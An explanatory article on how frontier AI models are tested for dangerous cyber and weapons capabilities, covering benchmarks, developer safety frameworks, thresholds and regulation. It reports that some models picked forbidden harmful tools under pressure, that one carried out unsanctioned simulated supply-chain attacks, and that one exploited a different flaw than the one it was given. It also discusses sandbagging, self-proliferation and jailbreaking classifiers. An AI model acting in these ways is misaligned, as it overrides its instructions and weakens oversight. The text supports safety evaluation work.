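# Dangerous Capability Evaluation of Frontier AI Models

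## What does a dangerous capability evaluation measure?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause serious harm or, in some cases, what harm it could cause on its own. These evaluations usually cover cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Developers and governments run them mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Nearly all are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

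A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries, regardless of what it would do in ordinary use. It differs from two similar tests. A harmful-output test measures whether a model gives harmful answers or refuses harmful requests, and a propensity test measures how likely a model is to use a capability unasked or against instructions.

### Capability, propensity and harmful output

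Suppose a practice computer holds a locked file containing one line of text. To measure capability, an evaluator tells the model to get the text by any means, then checks whether it returns the right line. To test for harmful output, the evaluator asks the model in a chat how to get into a colleague's locked file and records whether it refuses. To measure propensity, the evaluator gives the model a routine office task that opening the file would shorten, tells it to leave the file alone, and watches whether it obeys.

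The results can differ. A model may refuse the chat question every time but open the file within minutes when an evaluator tells it to. It passes the harmful-output test even though it has the capability. A weaker model may answer the question with steps that would not open the file. A model that refuses in chat and follows direct orders may still open the file during the chore because that saves time.

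The best-known harmful-output test of recent years works much like the chat question. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, collected 510 behaviours that most people would not want from a public model, ranging from cybercrime to copyright violation, and tried 18 methods of attack on 33 models. Their measure for a behaviour *y* is the attack success rate:

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

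Here x₁ to x_N are the prompts an attacker tries, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to each, and c is an automatic grader that gives 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The grader gives 1 for any clear attempt, even a failed one. If the request is for a program that secretly records keystrokes, code that does not run still counts as a success for the attacker. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to keep a model's ability out of the measure of its safety training. This mostly worked, as resistance to attack had no relation to size within a family of models. The exception was copyright, where the grader gave 1 only if the reply contained the protected text. The largest models resisted these attacks less well, probably because the smaller ones could not reproduce the text at all. If c instead checks that the program runs, or that the line from the locked file is correct, the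 same formula gives a capability score.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests propensity without requiring ability, by giving models simulated tools that would do the dangerous work for them. In each of 5,874 tasks, the model has a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions state that both reach the same goal and warn against the harmful tool. The safe tool then returns errors, while messages add pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the benchmark's measure of how often a model picks the harmful tool under pressure. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name but left its function and the warnings unchanged. A model's general ability did not predict its score well. Because the safe tool does not work, these percentages describe behaviour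 in a contrived dilemma and do not estimate the rate of misconduct in daily use.

Propensity tests have since become more like real work. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through the software it relies on.

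### Refusals and alarming answers

A refusal is evidence about a model's safeguards, not evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Safeguards are anything that keeps users from such abilities, including training to refuse, filters, and limits on access. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one underlying Claude model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are separate programs that watch a model's inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, came without the cyber safeguards. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, Fable 5 made no progress when the classifiers were set to block and nobody tried to get around them. But Mythos 5 was the most capable model on cyber tasks that Anthropic had evaluated up to then. On skills such as exploit development, it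 scored far above the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, though only modestly above its own predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview.

In normal operation, Fable 5 passes certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. Someone who tests the public version could therefore end up scoring the weaker model.

Refusal training hides ability in much the same way. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes current practice and was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. According to the report, standard safety training masks capabilities that even attackers with few resources could reach through jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) or a little extra training. Some developers therefore keep versions of their models that rarely refuse,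 for testing only. They also check whether a low score reflects refusals or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) before concluding that the model lacks the skill. These practices are part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance.

An alarming answer is also weak evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, since the answer may be wrong. In tests published in May 2024, AISI scored compliance (whether the model goes along with a harmful request) separately from correctness (whether its answer is right). It had no answer key for the harmful questions, so it asked the models harmless questions on neighbouring subjects, with and without a jailbreak, and found that the jailbreak did not substantially reduce correctness. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the harmful answers could have been correct too.

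A model's correct answer may not bring anyone closer to doing harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written in 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. A model can add some of the missing rungs, but others are physical. For example, it may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges. On this view, the important measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a dangerous task with a model than with the tools they already had. Uplift depends on who is using the model. A novice may lack a laboratory, while a state programme may lack only a piece of specialist advice, so the same answer helps them to very different degrees.

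### Strong and weak capability, strong and weak safeguards

Since capability and safeguards vary independently, a model can combine them in four ways.

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak capability** | Alarming answers, little real help. Risk is low until better tools or further training add ability. | Lowest risk. If the safeguards fail, they expose little. |
| **Strong capability** | Highest risk. Anyone with access to the model has the ability. | Risk depends on whether the safeguards hold and whether the model stays out of other hands. |

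The public models of early 2024 had weak safeguards and, for hacking, weak capability. Under AISI's fairly simple attacks, every model in its safeguard tests complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The best models could solve hacking exercises for high-school students but struggled with those for university students. A harmful-output test alone would have made these models look like the worst case. But most of them already answered expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training, so a model's place in the table can differ by subject.

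Fable 5 has strong capabilities and strong safeguards. A successful jailbreak of it matters far more than a jailbreak of a 2024 model because it unlocks more dangerous capabilities. Mythos 5 has had its cyber classifiers removed, so its main remaining protection is Anthropic's control over who may use it. Open-weight models lack that protection because anyone can download, run and alter their parameters, and a user with modest skill can train the refusals away. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap persists, whatever a closed model can do today will be available without dependable safeguards within a year.

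### Basic terms of computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, such as a login page that lets in anyone who leaves the password blank. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, so they have had no chance to fix it. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. The most severe exploits achieve arbitrary code execution, which means they run the attacker's own code on the target machine. Finding a vulnerability and turning it into an exploit are separate skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

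Most cyber evaluations use capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The solver must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by, for example, querying a server in the right way or breaking a weak cipher. Because the flag is the same every time, a computer can grade the result. For its 2024 tests, AISI used 83 public tasks written for high-school students and 12 for university students. It added 10 private tasks of its own, in case the models had seen solutions to the public ones in training. Each model had three attempts at a task and needed only one success to pass. This scoring suits a capability evaluation, which is meant to measure what a model can do more than how it typically performs.

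Capture-the-flag tasks cover only limited aspects of real attacks, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. A cyber range is more realistic. The model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network in many steps, breaking in and then moving from machine to machine. In early 2026, AISI tested seven language models on two ranges it had built.

### Where the tests came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) made the case for a new class of tests. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and non-profit groups. They noted that existing evaluations measured things like bias, truthfulness and toxicity, and that very few addressed harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities. Some, such as cyber-offense, weapons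 acquisition and persuasion, could be used offensively. Others, such as self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its environment and keep copies of itself running), would help a system evade human control.

The paper also distinguished capability from propensity, calling tests of the first "dangerous capability evaluations" and tests of the second "alignment evaluations". It offered a rule of thumb for combining them, which treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. The rule is deliberately pessimistic because developers cannot foresee every user or every safeguard failure. They start from the worst case and then argue that the actual risk is lower. Shevlane and colleagues did not think evaluation was enough by itself, and warned that good results could create false confidence.

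ARC Evals, a non-profit team that later became METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. At Google, Phuong and colleagues published a broader set of evaluations of the Gemini models in March 2024. These covered five areas, which *ANCHOR* (2026) lists as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first models of the family, reported that they solved entry-level capture-the-flag tasks but struggled with tasks that needed longer exploration and planning. As autonomous agents, they were not close to succeeding at most tasks that involved acquiring resources or improving themselves. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported a significant increase in cyber uplift, though it was still below Google's capability threshold,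 the level at which a developer has said it will add protections or hold a model back.

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covers trends in capabilities and safeguards separately.

Researchers still use HarmBench, which appeared in February 2024, for its original purpose. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as a measure of how robustly a model refuses under attack. No single benchmark has replaced it, but some harmful-output tests have moved from chat to agents, which are models that act on a computer by themselves. *ANCHOR* examines whether agents that can run commands will help malicious users produce harmful material. Tests of safeguards increasingly measure effort, such as the hours an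 expert needs to find a jailbreak, whereas older ones gave a percentage of refusals. To measure what an attacker could achieve with a model, evaluators use tasks with checkable results, cyber ranges, and uplift studies that compare people working with and without the model.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They have the most access to a model and know the most about how it works, but they also have a commercial interest in the result. Outside organisations, including private firms and non-profits, provide a check. Anthropic hired external firms to attack Fable 5's safeguards, and the security company Irregular worked with AISI to study how much text a model needs to read and write before its cyber ability shows. METR is the most prominent non-profit, and Anthropic cites METR's tests of AI research ability alongside its own for Claude Fable 5.1.

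AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In July 2026 the two published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have worked with AISI to test their most advanced models. Government evaluators can draw on security expertise and information that companies lack. But AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the science as too young for an outside evaluator to certify that a model is safe.

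## How do developers decide which capabilities are too dangerous?

Most leading developers publish their criteria in advance, in a document usually called a frontier safety framework. It names the abilities that could lead to severe harm, sets a capability threshold for each, and describes the protections that apply when a model reaches it. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September of that year. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

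### From threat model to safeguard

Developers start setting a threshold from a threat model, an account of who might attack, how, and what stops them today. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how companies build one. Analysts usually begin with the worst outcomes, often by studying past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that crippled companies around the world in 2017. They break the attack into a "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, and write down what they assume about the attacker's skills, money and tools. Then they look for bottlenecks, the steps where such an attacker tends to fail and where a model could help most.

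Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down a hospital's network and demand a ransom. It can already buy stolen passwords and launder money, but none of its members can write an exploit. Exploit writing is the bottleneck, so a sensible threshold would be the ability to give unskilled people working exploits for the kind of software hospitals run. No developer can test that directly, because it would mean giving the model to criminals and watching what they did with it, so the developer needs a substitute test, such as giving the model known flaws in similar software and counting how many it turns into exploits. If the count is high, the developer adds a protection aimed at the bottleneck, perhaps a classifier that blocks requests to write exploits.

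A hacking test may overstate the danger a model poses, because no defenders are monitoring the laboratory copy of the software. It may also understate the danger if attackers need only a hint but the test requires a finished exploit.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for companies to adapt, follows the same steps with specific numbers. The threat is a model that carries out damaging cyberattacks on its own, for no more than the cost of hiring human experts, so that attacks multiply until defenders cannot keep up. METR considers a model this capable when it can solve hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate. This measure is called a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Before developing such a model, the company must have security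 that keeps most malicious attackers from stealing its parameters. Before offering it to outsiders, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities. METR does not claim that these measures are sufficient. The eight-hour threshold also depends on the assumption that a model able to solve such challenges could carry out a damaging attack.

Developers could also base thresholds on compute or risk. A compute threshold, based on how much computation went into training, is the easiest to measure, but more computation does not always mean more danger. A risk threshold, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, addresses the harm people care about, but nobody can estimate those probabilities reliably. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two, and the Frontier Model Forum found them the most common choice for cyber risk. Some companies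 use outcomes instead. Meta's framework, for example, describes the automated takeover of a company-sized network with good security practices and fully updated software.

For cyberattacks, most frameworks contain some version of two thresholds: whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Almost every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step up. The frameworks cover highly skilled groups, such as government hacking units, in much less detail, although these groups could do the most damage with a model even though they gain less from it. There is also no agreed way to weigh a little help to thousands of novices against a lot of help to one group.

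### The cyber thresholds of three developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish cyber thresholds, but their levels do not correspond. In the table, Anthropic's two tiers come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's levels come from the second version of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's level comes from the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

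| Developer and level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, Tier 1** | Give meaningful technical help with active operations that use known techniques. Large operations still depend on people. | Informs the protections needed before broad release |
| **Anthropic, Tier 2** | Conduct operations "completely and autonomously", develop new offensive capabilities, and adapt to keep its foothold | Informs the protections needed before broad release |
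| **OpenAI, High** | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| **OpenAI, Critical** | Without human help, build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Safeguards already during development |
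| **Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1** | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Mitigation of what would otherwise be a heightened risk of severe harm |

A model can reach OpenAI's High level just by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's Tier 2 requires it to act with complete autonomy and do something new. The same model could therefore be High under OpenAI's framework and in Anthropic's lower tier. Google DeepMind's level refers to expected harm, so to apply it evaluators must also estimate how many attackers would use the model and what they would do with it.

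Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 on September 1, 2026. It wrote that the model was "getting closer to Tier 2" and completing more tasks autonomously, but that it had not yet seen novel offensive capability. It still considered the test results strong enough to justify extra safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. It applied the label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "alert threshold", which is set below the actual threshold to warn that a later version might soon cross it.

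Anthropic's tiers belong to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California law and other regulation. Anthropic keeps this framework separate from its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it can change as its view of best practice changes. The July 2026 version of the policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but no cyber threshold.

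Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds work similarly. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what criminals could already cause with existing resources such as search engines, textbooks and hacking tools.

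In the CSIS paper, Musheno describes an attacker's resources as a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for that attacker. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. A model that writes exploits might give the ransomware gang every resource it lacks. A model that writes persuasive scam emails would add little if the gang already writes good ones.

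Musheno argues that a test score means little until the evaluator has specified the outcome, the attacker and what the attacker already has. The evaluator then asks which bottleneck the model eases and how much faster, larger, more reliable or better hidden the attack becomes. The evaluator also considers what human work and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

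How dangerous a capability is depends heavily on when it is compared with existing tools. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic's draft framework for judging jailbreaks uses Log4Shell as an example. This severe vulnerability in widely used logging software was made public in December 2021. A model that found it before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today wouldn't help them because ordinary scanners already detect it.

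A moving baseline makes sense for a single flaw that defenders have had years to fix, but it is riskier for a model's abilities as a whole. If each of five successive models makes an attacker 10% more effective than the last, no single release looks significant, yet the fifth leaves the attacker 61% more effective than before the first (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Some biological thresholds avoid this by using a baseline from a fixed date. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives, as an example baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

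Developers also use "marginal risk" to compare themselves with competitors. In Anthropic's policy, a marginal risk analysis is an argument that its models add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The argument has some merit, because withholding a closed model protects few people if an attacker can download an equally capable open-weight one. But every developer can make the same argument about every other, and all of them could then release models that none would have released alone. The argument also depends on the rival model being equally capable and already available. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, which suggests that holding a model back could still give defenders some months to fix their software.

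If this kind of reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if it adds little to the risk others already pose.

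### The inability argument

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it is not capable enough to be dangerous. In November 2024, AISI wrote a template for making this argument about cyberattacks in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template starts with the claim that a model lacks the capabilities to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. It breaks the claim into specific threat models, derives simpler "proxy tasks" from each, and sets out how to test the model on those tasks and what results would support the claim.

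The underlying logic is short:

1. If the model could carry out the real attack, it could also do the easier proxy task.
2. It cannot do the proxy task, even when evaluators try hard to bring out its best performance.
3. So it cannot carry out the real attack.

The argument is valid, but either premise can be false. The proxy task may not be necessary for the attack, since a model could get in with a stolen password instead of the exploit that the test requires. Or the evaluators may not have tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

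In 2024, developers could argue fairly easily that their models were far from dangerous at cyberattacks, since the best models in AISI's tests struggled with hacking exercises for university students. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. The version in force from May 2025 to February 2026 allowed the company to release a model that was far enough from the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place.

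Once a model passes the proxy tasks, the second premise is false and the argument no longer supports any conclusion. The model may still be unable to carry out the real attack, which is harder than the proxy tasks, but the developer has lost its reason for thinking so and has to find a harder test or a different argument.

Cyber evaluation has largely reached this point. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Anthropic has dropped another benchmark from its system cards because it had become too easy. The remaining argument for inability is that Mythos 5.1 has not shown novel offensive capability, which is weaker evidence than a failed test unless the evaluators gave the model a fair chance to show it.

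Anthropic now bases its argument for the public version on safeguards. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 fired throughout Anthropic's cyber tests, and flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, as they did with Fable 5. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion would hold however capable the underlying model was, but only while the classifiers work, and Anthropic describes jailbreaking them as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

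The same problem has appeared outside cybersecurity. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

### Vague thresholds and interested judges

Many thresholds depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these have no agreed meaning. "State of the art" security has no settled meaning either, although several frameworks use a well-defended target as a marker. Two companies could therefore draw different conclusions from the same results without either breaking its own rules.

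In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls these decisions "a function of vibes". He says the company gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers go up, and decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions and agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but he asks what higher number would have changed the answer. He also disputes Anthropic's finding that the model had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, citing a METR estimate that AI was already making such research inside the company about 1.9 times as fast.

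The people who decide work for the company that wants to sell the model, and they can change the rules. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its threshold for autonomous replication so that reaching it would lead to more testing and preparation instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. It explained that the abilities it had first described no longer seemed to justify those safeguards. It made a larger change in February 2026. The original policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue,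 the least careful ones set the pace.

Developers have a good reason to keep thresholds vague, since tests go out of date quickly and a fixed score may turn out to be far from the danger it was meant to mark. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024 partly because they could miss new risks or trigger too early. Microsoft also prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, though xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. As a compromise, developers could publish which results would change their decision before each round of testing, then revise these criteria for the next model. This would answer Mowshowitz's question without tying a company to an old benchmark for years.

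Outside review is the remedy for the conflict of interest, which flexibility does not address. Anthropic uses external testers and plans to have an outside party check, roughly once a year, whether it has followed its own procedures. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of any risk report. But such a review is compulsory only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so alarming cyber abilities alone would not trigger one. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

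Companies sometimes act before a threshold requires them to, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 and OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Those two decisions are reassuring, but because a threshold did not determine them, they are weak evidence of what either company would do if a threshold required a sacrifice.

### What the law requires

Several laws now make parts of these voluntary frameworks mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also publish a risk summary before releasing a powerful new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for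 measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Both SB 53 and the EU code let developers choose their own thresholds. Under METR's sample framework, which draws mainly on the EU code, the company carries out a full risk assessment before release, usually repeats it every six months for its most capable models, and gives independent evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual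 independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

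## How is the ability to attack computer systems tested?

Evaluators use several kinds of test to decide whether a model has reached a cyber threshold. The tests differ mainly in how closely they resemble a real attack. The simplest are written questions. Capture-the-flag tasks give the model a small system to break into, exploit-development tasks give it a known flaw in real software to exploit, and cyber ranges give it a whole simulated network to attack. More realistic tests take much longer to build and run, so evaluators have fewer of them. In spring 2026, AISI had 95 narrow tasks but only two ranges.

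### Knowledge questions

In a question-and-answer test, an evaluator asks a model hundreds of questions and scores the answers automatically. A question might ask which of four network protocols sends passwords unencrypted. AISI describes this kind of test as a common way to assess capabilities quickly.

A low score on a multiple-choice test suggests that the model lacks background knowledge an attacker would need. A high score means much less, because a real attacker has no list of options and has to notice that a particular machine uses a weak protocol, work out how to exploit it, and try something else when that fails. AISI began testing cyber abilities in 2023 by probing models in chat, but moved to practical tasks as the models improved.

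### Capture-the-flag tasks

AISI's suite of 95 capture-the-flag tasks covers reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), attacks on websites, cryptography, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the suite's four difficulty tiers as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

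No model could complete an expert-tier task before April 2025. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at these tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 68.6%, GPT-5.4 in 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 48.6%. GPT-5.5 also took about 10 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering puzzle that would take a human expert an estimated 12 hours.

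GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is too small to mean much. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published a few weeks earlier, reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, which differs from its later score by more than GPT-5.5's lead. The gap of about 20 points between these two models and the other two is more informative.

Scores also depend on how many attempts count. AISI reports the average success rate of a single attempt, whereas OpenAI used to credit a model with a capture-the-flag task if any of 12 attempts worked. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

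1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 20% of the time would score 20% by AISI's method and about 93% by OpenAI's. In practice the difference is usually smaller, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to fail the same way each time.

The best-known public set of capture-the-flag tasks is Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions. The tasks were recent as of 2024 and vary widely in difficulty, so that the set could track models from beginner to expert level. Anthropic used Cybench when it began running cyber evaluations in February 2025, with Claude Sonnet 3.7. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could solve nearly all of it, so Cybench can no longer separate the best models. OpenAI has stopped using its own capture-the-flag set for the same reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

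Even new tests of isolated skills quickly become too easy to measure further progress. SRE-Bench contains 262 reverse-engineering challenges made from privately written programs, so that models cannot have seen them in training. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fully solved 99.2% of them within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Success at these tasks shows that a model has particular skills, but not that it can choose the right skill in an unfamiliar network or combine several over days. The tasks are also solvable by design, since someone put the weakness there for the solver to find.

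### Exploit development

Exploit-development tests give the model a known flaw in real software and measure whether it can turn that flaw into a working attack. Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success. A crash shows that the model can trigger the flaw, but an attacker who wants to steal data must also control what the program does next, which is much harder.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades the stages in between. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 is a hard target with several layers of defence, which stay on during the test. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws. The model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw, the change that fixed it, and ordinary debugging tools, but no example of an attack. It has 300 turns, each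 made up of some reasoning and one use of a tool.

The benchmark has 16 milestones in five tiers. The model must reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain some control inside V8's sandbox (a walled-off area of memory meant to contain damage), get beyond the sandbox, and take over the program to run its own code. An automated checker tests every milestone with fresh random values, so a model cannot pass by claiming success or repeating an earlier answer.

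Lee and Brumley gave nine models three attempts at each flaw and counted every milestone a model reached in any attempt. For five of the models, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached at least one milestone in each tier. The last column counts only arbitrary code execution.

| Model | Reached faulty code | Triggered flaw | Some control inside sandbox | Got beyond sandbox | Ran its own code |
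|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reaching the faulty code takes little more than reading, because the fix shows where it is. Mythos Preview did about a third better than GPT-5.5 at triggering the flaw. Most of the difference between the models was in running their own code, which a test that stopped at crashes would not have measured. Mythos Preview succeeded at this 18 times and GPT-5.5 never did.

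GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, instead of their standard set-up. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported slightly higher numbers from the public leaderboard, with 21 flaws for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5 when the models got occasional prompts. Lack of time does not seem to explain the weaker models' failures, since many stalled well before their 300 turns ran out.

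Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. This cost per flaw is far less than Google's bounty, but the bounty also requires the exploit to work against the current version of V8.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests exploit development across a wider range of software. It has 898 tasks based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the fix. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret that it can read only by running unauthorised code. A second AI agent then checks that the model used the intended flaw rather than an easier way in.

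Evaluators can switch individual defences on and off to see how much protection each one gives. With standard defences off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. None of the other four models solved more than 15. With the defences on, success rates fell substantially but not to zero.

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17% of the total. This understates its skill because some of the flaws cannot lead to code execution. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable tasks.

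Newer models have done much better. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because the model could have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different V8 flaw, and used that one to run its code.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since some of the new flaws may be harder to exploit or may not allow code execution. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, and during the test it found and used two zero-days.

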